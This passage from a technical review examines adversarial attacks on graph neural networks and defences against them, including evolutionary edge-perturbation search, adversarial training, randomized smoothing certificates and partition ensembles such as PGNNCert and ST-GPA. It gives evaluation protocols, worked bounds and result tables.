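Adaptive attacks inserted more edges than they deleted, but deletions were disproportionately useful against GRAND, GNNGuard and one other defence. A defender who sets p_add to zero because known attacks mostly insert edges should therefore check that an attacker can't exploit that choice by deleting edges.

### Searching without gradients

Gradient-based attacks are themselves imperfect. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in an edge's weight, but an attacker must add or remove the whole edge. Two changes that are each harmful on their own can also cancel out. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, avoid gradients with an evolutionary search:

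1. Start with many random sets of edge changes, all within the budget.
2. Apply each set to the graph and record the network's accuracy.
3. Keep the most harmful sets and combine parts of them to make new ones.
4. Replace some changes at random, with at least one end of each new edge at a target that the network still classifies correctly.
5. Repeat from step 2.

EvA reduced accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best previous attack. It also kept improving with more computation, while the leading gradient-based attack hardly improved. So even an adaptive gradient attack, the recommended standard a few years earlier, can miss much of a network's weakness.

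The method suits ensembles because it needs only their predictions. It works with hard voting, which has no useful gradient, and the attacker doesn't have to model how the copies are made. However, it takes a lot of computation. A search with 500 sets of changes and 200 generations would evaluate the defence 100,000 times. For 100 networks, this means ten million forward passes, or about 14 hours at 5 milliseconds each. If the defence makes new random copies at every evaluation, a set could survive by luck, so the attacker should test the leading sets on several random draws of the copies.

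Akhondzadeh and colleagues consider only evasion attacks. Under poisoning, every evaluation would require a newly trained ensemble, and training ten million ensembles at 0.63 seconds each would take 73 days. A tester would need to run a much smaller search or use gradients.

### Adversarial training as an alternative

Adversarial training also shows the network altered graphs, but an attack chooses the alterations instead of chance. At each training step, the defender attacks the current network and then trains it on the result:

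$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\tilde A\in\Phi(A)}\ \sum_{i\ \text{labelled}}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde A,X)_i,\,y_i\big)$$

Gosch and colleagues found a basic flaw in earlier evaluations of adversarial training. On the usual citation benchmarks, the network sees the clean test nodes and their edges during training. A defence could therefore achieve perfect robustness to evasion by storing the clean graph and using it in place of any altered one, even if it could not handle new data. In practice, most of the robustness reported in earlier work came from training on labels that a first network had predicted for the test nodes from the clean graph, rather than from the adversarial training.

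They therefore kept the test nodes out of the training graph. They also replaced the GCN with GPRGNN, which first processes each node's features and then learns how much weight to give to neighbours at each distance. The table shows each network's accuracy under an attack adapted to it, with a budget of 25%.

| Network and training | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | PubMed, clean | PubMed, attacked |
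|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary | 79.9% | 47.9% | 77.4% | 52.8% |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 81.8% | 61.7% | 78.8% | 54.0% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial | 82.4% | 70.0% | 80.5% | 74.7% |

These are averages over three splits, with standard errors of at most 1.8 points. The evidence is much stronger than for any of the perturbed-copy methods, because the attacks were adaptive and the test nodes were new. On Cora, more than half of the improvement over the GCN came from the architecture, while on PubMed nearly all of it came from the adversarial training and the predicted labels used with it.

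The attack in the table could add or delete at most half as many edges at a node as the node had, rounded down. It therefore could not change the edge of a node that had only one, but it could still affect the prediction for that node by changing its neighbour's other edges. Without this local limit, the adversarially trained network scored 66.3% on Cora and 68.8% on PubMed. Gosch and colleagues defend the limit by arguing that an attacker who replaces a node's whole neighbourhood may have changed the node's correct class.

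GNN-Ensemble's evasion tests on Cora and PubMed used the flawed setting. Its networks did not train on predicted labels for the test nodes, so the setting probably gave them a smaller advantage, but only a test on held-out nodes would show how much of the ensemble's robustness remains without it.

Adversarial training is less suitable against poisoning. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that it needs to start from the clean graph, and that applying it to a poisoned graph might even reinforce the attack. A perturbed-copy ensemble also starts from the poisoned graph, but its random deletions at least remove some of the false edges.

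### Pairing a GNN with a network that ignores edges

β-GNN, the weighted pair of a GNN and an MLP, is a cheaper alternative that Aslan and colleagues tested under poisoning. When Metattack changed 20% of Cora's edges, the pair scored almost 10 points more than the GCN alone, at a cost of less than half a point on the clean graph. The standard deviations over ten training runs on the attacked graph were 0.7 points for the GCN and 2.4 for the pair, so variation between runs can't explain the gain.

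| Attack | GCN | MLP | β-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, Metattack, 10% of edges | 74.8% | 63.5% | 76.7% |
| Cora, Metattack, 20% of edges | 58.7% | 63.3% | 68.6% |
| Cora, Nettack, 5 changes per target | 52.8% | 60.2% | 64.0% |
| PubMed, Metattack, 20% of edges | 77.2% | 84.3% | 86.3% |
| PubMed, Nettack, 5 changes per target | 68.9% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Chameleon, Metattack, 20% of edges | 51.5% | 48.3% | 52.7% |

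On a heavily attacked graph, any defence should beat the accuracy in the MLP column. On PubMed under Nettack, the pair was less accurate than the MLP, so the defender would have done better to ignore the edges. On Chameleon, where linked pages tend to differ, the pair was hardly more accurate than the GCN.

With GPRGNN in place of the GCN, β-GNN reached 74.8% on Cora under the 20% attack, about the same as GCN-Jaccard's 74.1%. It lost less accuracy on the clean graph, where it scored 83.5% against GCN-Jaccard's 80.7%.

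Aslan and colleagues did not test β-GNN against an adaptive attack, which could exploit an obvious weakness. The weight β is a single number for the whole graph, and only labelled nodes influence it. An attacker could leave the neighbourhoods of labelled nodes alone, so that the GNN still looks reliable and β stays high, and concentrate the changes around test nodes. Combining an MLP at a fixed weight would avoid this problem but reduce accuracy on the clean graph more.

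### A test protocol

A defender can test an ensemble as follows:

1. Write down the threat model. Include a limit per node as well as one for the whole graph, and state whether the attacker may delete edges or change features. Assume that the attacker knows the method and, for evasion, the trained weights, but not future random draws.
2. Choose the baselines: a single tuned network of the same type, an MLP, k networks trained on the unchanged graph, and GCN-Jaccard or GNNGuard. The k networks show whether the perturbed copies add any protection.
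3. For evasion, keep the test nodes and their edges out of training. For poisoning, retrain every network on the attacked graph.
4. Begin with ready-made attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues published the altered graphs from their experiments, and a defence that fails on one of them needs no further testing. Passing is weak evidence, since GCN-SVD would have partly passed on the graphs made for the other defences.
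5. Attack the combined prediction with gradients, averaging over networks and random copies. For poisoning, compute the gradient through the training of a few base networks with different seeds.
6. Search without gradients as well. For a single target, try every edge change at the target and its neighbours, make the most harmful one and repeat. A four-edge Cora node has about 13,500 such changes at each step, so screen them on ten networks and check the best few on the full ensemble.
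7. Measure the result on new random draws. At each budget, report the strongest attack found, with the mean and standard error over at least five data splits.

A test also needs enough targets. If two defences disagree on a fifth of the targets, an 8-point difference needs about 120 targets to reach two standard errors. The edge dithering experiment that found an 8-point gain used about a third as many.

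### Signs of false robustness

Several patterns in the results suggest that the attack failed for reasons other than a good defence:

- The attack barely harms the undefended network. It is then too weak to compare defences.
- A transferred attack does more damage than the adaptive one. Adaptive attacks were the strongest in 15 of 16 cases in Mujkanovic and colleagues' comparison, so the adaptive attack probably has a fault.
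- Search without gradients succeeds where the gradient attack fails. The defence may be hiding its gradients while remaining just as vulnerable.
- The attack works with one random seed and fails with others. It has fitted itself to a single draw and needs averaging.
- Accuracy stays high however many edges the attacker changes around a target. With budgets up to twice the number of edges, Mujkanovic and colleagues misclassified virtually all their targets. An ensemble that includes an MLP can legitimately level off near the MLP's accuracy, but a higher plateau suggests a weak attack or a network that has memorised the clean graph.
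- The lead over the baseline is the same with and without the attack. The ensemble is then simply a more accurate classifier, and its perturbed copies have not made it any harder to attack.

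## Proving that an attacker cannot change the vote

A defence that survives every known attack may still fail against a new one. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated number of edge changes can alter a prediction. Voting makes such proofs practical because the defender only has to bound how many votes an attacker can change, without analysing the networks themselves. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test nodes whose predictions are correct and provably stable for a given number of edge changes.

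Randomized smoothing certifies predictions against evasion attacks by running one network on many randomly perturbed copies of the graph. Partition ensembles certify predictions against poisoning attacks by training many networks, each on a separate part of the edges or labels.

### How a vote share limits an evasion attack

In symbols, the smoothed prediction that Bojchevski and colleagues use for a node in graph G is

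$$g(G)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big(f(\tilde G)=c\big)$$

where f is the trained network and G̃ is a random copy drawn with given values of p_keep and p_add. Let p be the winning class's share of the votes over all possible copies, and let q = 1 − p_keep be the chance that a copy drops a given edge.

The argument is simplest when p_add is zero. Suppose the attacker inserts r edges. A copy of the attacked graph lacks all of them with probability qʳ, and such a copy is just a random copy of the original graph, so the winning class still gets a share p of these votes. In the worst case it gets none of the others. Its new share is therefore

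$$p_{\text{attacked}}\ \ge\ q^{\,r}\,p$$

If the attacker deletes r edges instead, the roles are reversed. A copy of the original graph lacks those edges with probability qʳ, and it then looks like a copy of the attacked graph. In the worst case, every other copy of the original graph voted for the winning class, which gives

$$p_{\text{attacked}}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-p}{q^{\,r}}$$

In both cases the prediction is safe if the bound is above one half. The table shows the vote share needed when copies keep 20% of the edges.

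| Edges changed | Share needed, insertions | Share needed, deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| 3 | 97.7% | 74.4% |
| 4 | impossible | 79.5% |
| 10 | impossible | 94.6% |
| 20 | impossible | 99.4% |

Even a unanimous vote can't certify a prediction against more than three insertions here, although attackers prefer insertions. However, Bojchevski and colleagues point out that the graph the defender sees may already have been attacked. Deleting the false edges would then recover the clean graph, so a certificate against deletions proves that the prediction would be the same on the clean graph. An attacker who stays within the stated budget can still change the vote, but can't get the wrong answer certified.

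### Certifying insertions by adding random edges

Certifying the vote against more insertions into a clean graph requires copies that also contain random insertions, which make a false edge less conspicuous. If each copy keeps an existing edge with probability p_keep = 0.4 and adds an absent one with probability p_add = 0.2, an edge missing from the clean graph appears in 20% of the copies, or in 40% if the attacker inserts it.

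Suppose the winning class has 90% of the votes. In the worst case, as many of these votes as possible come from copies without the edge, because the attack makes those copies rarer. All copies without the edge then vote for the class, and their share of the total falls from 80% to 60%. The class's other 10% comes from half of the copies with the edge, and the attack raises this contribution to 20%. The class therefore keeps at least 60% + 20% = 80% of the votes. Without random insertions, the guarantee at the same p_keep would be only 0.6 × 90% = 54%.

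With r inserted edges, the copies fall into r + 1 groups according to how many of those edges they contain. A copy with j of them is

$$\left(\frac{p_{\text{add}}}{p_{\text{keep}}}\right)^{j}\left(\frac{1-p_{\text{add}}}{1-p_{\text{keep}}}\right)^{r-j}$$

times as likely to come from the clean graph as from the attacked one. The calculation fills the groups with the winning class's votes in decreasing order of this ratio until they account for p, then adds up those groups' probabilities under the attack. It considers only the changed edges, so its cost doesn't grow with the graph. Earlier methods needed a number of groups that grew with the square of the input size, which for a graph means the fourth power of the number of nodes.

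The result holds for changes anywhere in the graph and for any base network, but the vote is steadier with some networks than with others. Bojchevski and colleagues tested changes to graph structure and could certify more nodes with APPNP than with a GCN or a GAT. APPNP classifies each node from its features first, then spreads the predictions over the edges. The researchers still concluded that none of the three networks was really robust to changed edges, and they found insertions hardest to certify.

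### The sampling error

Nobody can run the network on every possible copy, so the defender estimates p from N random ones and uses a lower confidence limit in its place. If all N votes agree, the limit at error probability α is

$$\underline p=\alpha^{1/N}$$

With α = 1%, the lower confidence bound on the vote share after a unanimous vote is 99.54% for 1,000 copies and 99.954% for 10,000. This small difference matters because certifying many deletions requires a share very close to 100%. At p_keep = 0.2, a unanimous vote certifies 21 deletions with 1,000 copies, 31 with 10,000, and 51 with the million copies that Bojchevski and colleagues used.

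The error probability applies to each node separately, so at 1%, up to about ten of 1,000 certificates could be wrong on average. The proof also applies to the exact vote share. The deployed system estimates its votes on the attacked graph from a sample too, so a close vote can still come out wrong by chance.

A defender can certify an ensemble against evasion because the base network can itself be random. Each vote comes from one of the k networks, picked at random and run on a newly perturbed copy of the graph. Certification requires thousands of votes, but k can be smaller.

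### Noise against accuracy

Random insertions quickly make a graph unusable. On Cora-ML, p_add = 0.2 gives each node about 560 random neighbours, while p_keep = 0.4 leaves it only 2.3 of its real ones. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AuditVotes*, measured the damage and proposed a repair that cleans each noisy copy before the network reads it:

1. Compute a similarity score for every pair of nodes from their features alone. In the best of three versions, the score averages several cosine similarities, each with its own learned weights on the features.
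2. Draw a random copy of the graph.
3. Remove edges with low scores and link unlinked pairs with high scores. The thresholds depend on how many edges the noise is expected to have added and dropped.
4. Let the network vote on the repaired copy.

If the attacker can't change features, the certificate still holds, because the repair and the network together form another base network. The scores need computing only once. The table shows certified accuracy with 10,000 copies and an error probability of 0.1%, on test nodes that were absent from the training graph. The two types of noise give certificates against different attacks.

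| Graph | Attack and noise | Method | No changes | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | Deletions (p_keep = 0.2, p_add = 0) | Plain | 78.1% | 65.1% | 54.9% | 48.8% |
| | | Repaired | 79.3% | 70.4% | 66.0% | 61.4% |
| Cora-ML | Insertions (p_keep = 0.4, p_add = 0.2) | Plain | 14.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| | | Repaired | 75.0% | 72.7% | 71.9% | 71.2% |
| PubMed | Deletions (p_keep = 0.2, p_add = 0) | Plain | 78.8% | 71.2% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
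| | | Repaired | 80.0% | 78.6% | 76.1% | 66.2% |
| PubMed | Insertions (p_keep = 0.4, p_add = 0.2) | Plain | out of memory | – | – | – |
| | | Repaired | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Plain smoothing with random insertions was 14.0% accurate on Cora-ML, about the same as guessing among seven classes. Its accuracy stayed the same at every budget, as it would if the network gave every node the same class. An attacker could not change such predictions, but they would be useless. The repair raised accuracy by about 60 percentage points. It also slightly shortened the whole procedure, from 9 minutes 46 seconds to 9 minutes 4 seconds, because the repaired copies have fewer edges to process.

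The repaired PubMed results don't change with the budget either. At 80%, the network is clearly doing more than repeating one answer. But since the repair rebuilds the graph from feature similarity, the network may be relying almost entirely on features, which would also keep the results flat. On T-Finance, a graph of financial transactions, a different version of the repair also scored 86.8% at every budget from 0 to 30 insertions.

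Lai and colleagues add a filter that discards votes cast with low confidence. On Cora-ML, it raised certified accuracy for 20 deletions from 61.4% to 66.7%. They claim that the guarantee holds for any filter that looks only at the random copy, but the proof assumes that filtering doesn't change how the remaining votes are distributed over the groups of copies. A counterexample uses the single inserted edge from before, with p_keep = 0.4 and p_add = 0.2:

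- The network votes for class A if a copy lacks the edge and for class B if it contains it.
- The filter keeps every vote for B but only 60% of the votes for A.
- On the clean graph, A wins by 0.48 to 0.20, or 71% of the counted votes. The paper's condition certifies this prediction.
- On the attacked graph, A loses by 0.36 to 0.40.

A defender can keep the filter and avoid the error by computing each class's share over all the copies, including those whose votes the filter discards. Lai and colleagues did not do this when they computed certified accuracies with the filter, so those accuracies are not reliable guarantees.

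### Extending the argument to poisoning

Smoothing can also cover poisoning if the base function includes training. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes treating training and prediction as a single function of the graph, so that poisoning becomes a change to the function's input.

An ensemble of networks trained on independent random copies fits this description if each network also predicts from its own copy, so that each prediction is one sampled vote. Suppose 100 networks at p_keep = 0.4 and p_add = 0 all agree. With 99% confidence, the true share of votes for their answer is at least 95.5%. If the graph is clean, this certifies the answer against one inserted edge, since 0.6 × 95.5% = 57% is still a majority, but not against two. If the training graph is already poisoned, the same vote proves that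 removing any four edges would not have changed the answer. At p_keep = 0.9, no vote can certify the answer against even one insertion.

These guarantees are weak because one false edge can enter many copies, about 40 of 100 even at p_keep = 0.4. The defender can get much stronger guarantees by drawing the copies jointly, so that each edge appears in exactly one of them.

### One edge, one vote

A partition ensemble assigns every edge to one of k parts and trains one network on each part. A hash function turns the edge's description into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same edge. The remainder after dividing that number by k determines the part. Inserting or deleting an edge therefore changes only one part, so at most one network votes differently.

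In the worst case, that network switches its vote from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If n_c networks vote for the winning class c, its prediction survives r changed edges as long as

$$r\le\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

The term 𝟏[c′ < c] is 1 if the rival class has a lower number and 0 otherwise. It is included because the class with the lower number wins a tie.

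Suppose 100 networks cast 70 votes for one class, 20 for another and ten for the rest. After 25 changed edges, the count could be 45 to 45. A tie goes to the class with the lower class number, so the guarantee covers 25 changes if that is the original class and 24 if it is the rival. With 26 changes, the count could be 44 to 46, and the rival would win whichever class has the lower number. A unanimous vote of 100 survives 49 or 50 changes, depending on the same tie-break, compared with a single insertion for the random copies above. The guarantee also involves no sampling error.

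The proof has some requirements that an implementation could easily break:

- The part to which an edge belongs must depend only on things the attacker can't change, such as the two nodes' numbers or features. If it depended on the edge's position in a list, one insertion could move many other edges.
- Training must be deterministic, with fixed random seeds. Otherwise a network could change its vote even though its part stayed the same.
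- Each network must also predict from its own part. If it read the whole graph, one false edge could affect every vote.
- The networks can't exchange predictions during training. GEL's penalty for disagreement would let one poisoned network influence all the others.

Moving an edge counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, and can affect two parts.

The same construction works for evasion if one trained network votes on the k parts of the graph. Lai and colleagues tested such a method, GNNCert, on Cora-ML with 20 parts. Its accuracy was 68.3% on the clean graph, and its certified accuracy was 65.1% for seven changed edges but only 5.7% for ten. With 20 votes, ten changes can turn even a unanimous result into a tie, and only the class with the lowest number wins a tie against every other class, which presumably explains the drop. Plain smoothing, set up to certify deletions, had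 an accuracy of 78.1% on the clean graph and a certified accuracy of 54.9% for ten changes, but it took 21 seconds to make its predictions, compared with 0.02 seconds for GNNCert. Repairing the parts using feature similarity raised GNNCert's accuracy to 77.0% on the clean graph and its certified accuracy to 74.2% for seven changes.

### PGNNCert

Li and colleagues built the poisoning version, PGNNCert, in two forms. The first assigns each edge to a part by hashing its two node numbers. The second treats every edge as two directed edges and puts all of a node's outgoing edges in the same part. An attacker who adds a new node with any number of edges therefore affects only one network in the second form, but may affect a different network with each edge in the first.

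With 50 parts, the ensemble can certify its vote against at most 25 changes. Li and colleagues give this limit for both forms, but in the second form each changed edge can affect two parts when the task is to classify nodes, so the limit for edge changes alone is 12.

The loss of clean accuracy was small. An ordinary GCN scored 73% on Cora-ML, and both forms of PGNNCert scored 68%. On PubMed the GCN scored 86%, against 83% for the first form and 85% for the second, and on Citeseer PGNNCert was one point more accurate than the GCN. For the second form on Cora-ML with 60 parts, certified accuracy against up to 25 changes was 58.8%. When Metattack made 40 changes, more than the certificate covers, accuracy was still 66.1%. Li and colleagues say the main limitation is the computation needed to train k networks.

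These accuracies look surprisingly good, given that each network receives only a fiftieth of the edges. This is probably because the networks can classify most papers from their words.

### What the parts lack

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* examined why partitioning works less well for graphs than for images. Splitting the data into k parts can certify at most k/2 changes, so a strong guarantee needs many parts. CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, has 50,000 training images, enough for 1,000 parts of 50 images each. The Cora-ML graph has only 7,981 edges. With 50 parts, each network gets about 160 edges for 2,810 nodes. With more parts, the graphs have almost no connections, and at 800 parts each has only about ten edges.

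Attackers may also poison labels, and partitioning the labels to defend against this causes a similar problem. Splitting Cora-ML's labels into 80 parts gave each network about ten. The experiment reserved half of these for choosing the best point in training, which left about five to learn from. Accuracy fell to about 40% with 80 parts and just over 20% with 100.

The ST-GPA (self-training graph partition aggregation) method fills in the missing labels and edges separately within each part of the graph. A poisoned item can still affect only one network, so the vote-margin theorem applies unchanged.

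For labels, each network goes through two rounds. The first spreads the known labels along the edges, which the defender trusts in this setting, by repeating

$$S^{(i+1)}=\alpha\,\hat A\,S^{(i)}+(1-\alpha)\,Y$$

where Y records the known labels, Â is the normalised matrix of edges and S holds each node's score for each class. The setting α was 0.9. The 50 highest-scoring nodes in each class receive pseudo-labels, which are guesses that the network then treats as real labels. A GNN trains on the enlarged set, and its 50 most confident predictions per class become further pseudo-labels for the final network. This order works better than the reverse because spreading labels requires no training and can start from ten examples.

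For edges, the procedure is:

1. Train a GNN on the few edges in the part, with all the features and labels.
2. Find the pairs of nodes that it most confidently places in the same class.
3. Link those pairs, adding up to 20 times as many synthetic edges as the original graph had real ones.
4. Train a second GNN on the real and synthetic edges together, and use its vote.

If both labels and edges may be poisoned, the method partitions both, adds synthetic edges first and then fills in the labels.

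### ST-GPA's accuracy and running time

The repair brought clean accuracy back to between 70% and 80% in most experiments. In a comparison of three base networks, it reached about 80% with partitioned labels, 76% with partitioned edges and 67% with both. Certified accuracy also fell more slowly as the number of changes grew, though for edge attacks the paper shows this only in plots. With 800 parts, it could certify at most 400 changed edges, or 5% of the edges in Cora-ML.

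For label attacks, ST-GPA can be compared in one table with LabelCert, an exact method that applies to infinitely wide networks and very small label sets. On a two-class version of Cora-ML, when an attacker could flip 5% of the labels, ST-GPA certified 66.5% of test nodes and LabelCert certified 68.7%. At 10%, ST-GPA certified 36.2% and LabelCert 32.6%. ST-GPA's result at 5% has a standard deviation of 17.8 points over repeated runs, so only the result at 10% suggests a difference.

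Predictions are much harder to certify when an attacker can poison both labels and edges. The smaller graphs could be divided into only about ten parts, and hardly any predictions could then be certified against even a single change.

The table gives the running time per part on an older graphics card, and that time multiplied by the number of parts. The edge timings are for one synthetic edge per original edge, and using more synthetic edges per original edge takes longer.

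| Graph | What is partitioned | Time per part | Parts | Total, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | Labels | 6.4 s | 80 | 9 minutes |
| Cora-ML | Edges | 1.9 s | 800 | 25 minutes |
| PubMed | Edges | 9.3 s | 800 | 2 hours |

When the edges are partitioned on Cora-ML, training without synthetic edges takes about a third of the time, finding the synthetic edges takes 7%, and training on them takes the rest. On a citation graph with 169,343 nodes, each part took 68 seconds, and the edge method did not scale to the large number of synthetic edges it would need there.

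ST-GPA assumes that linked nodes tend to share a class. On artificial graphs, it began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did. In Cora, 81% of edges join nodes of the same class.

### A network that ignores edges is already immune

An MLP's certified accuracy against edge attacks equals its clean accuracy at every attack budget, and the ST-GPA paper treats any certified accuracy below that level as trivial. The table gives the paper's unpartitioned baselines, trained with labels for 30% of the nodes.

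| Graph | MLP | GCN | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% | 85.1% |
| Citeseer | 70.4% | 67.5% | 72.3% |
| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% | 83.4% |
| PubMed | 73.1% | 83.7% | 87.5% |

On Citeseer, the MLP beats even the unprotected GCN, so certifying a GCN of this kind has no benefit there. On Cora-ML, the two differ by fewer than five points. When the ST-GPA researchers reran PGNNCert with 60 parts on its own data splits, its certified accuracy was below the MLP's on every graph they tried. Lai and colleagues do not compare their certified results with an MLP. Their certified accuracy of 71.2% for 20 insertions on Cora-ML is below the MLP's 74.0% in the table, but their networks had fewer than half as many labels, which would have lowered an MLP's score too.

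An MLP depends more heavily than a GNN on the number of labels. With the 140 labels of the standard Cora split, a network without edges scored only 55.1%, compared with 67.8% here with about 800. Certificates for GNNs can therefore be most useful when labels are scarce and features are weak.

A poorly trained MLP makes the test too easy. In the β-GNN experiments, an MLP scored 84.3% on PubMed, 11 points more than the MLP in the table. The two studies may have used different training nodes, but an MLP that accurate would match the unpartitioned GCN and leave ST-GPA with no advantage on PubMed.

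The paper compares ST-GPA with a plain MLP, but a more demanding baseline is possible. When the edges of Cora-ML are split into 800 parts, each ST-GPA network has about ten real edges and up to 160,000 synthetic ones derived from its own predictions. A defender could leave out the ten real edges, train an MLP, link the nodes it places in the same class and train a GCN on those links alone. No edge change could affect this system, and its accuracy should be close to that of ST-GPA. The paper does not test this alternative, so ST-GPA's two- to three-point lead over the plain MLP with partitioned edges may come from the self-training and not from the graph.
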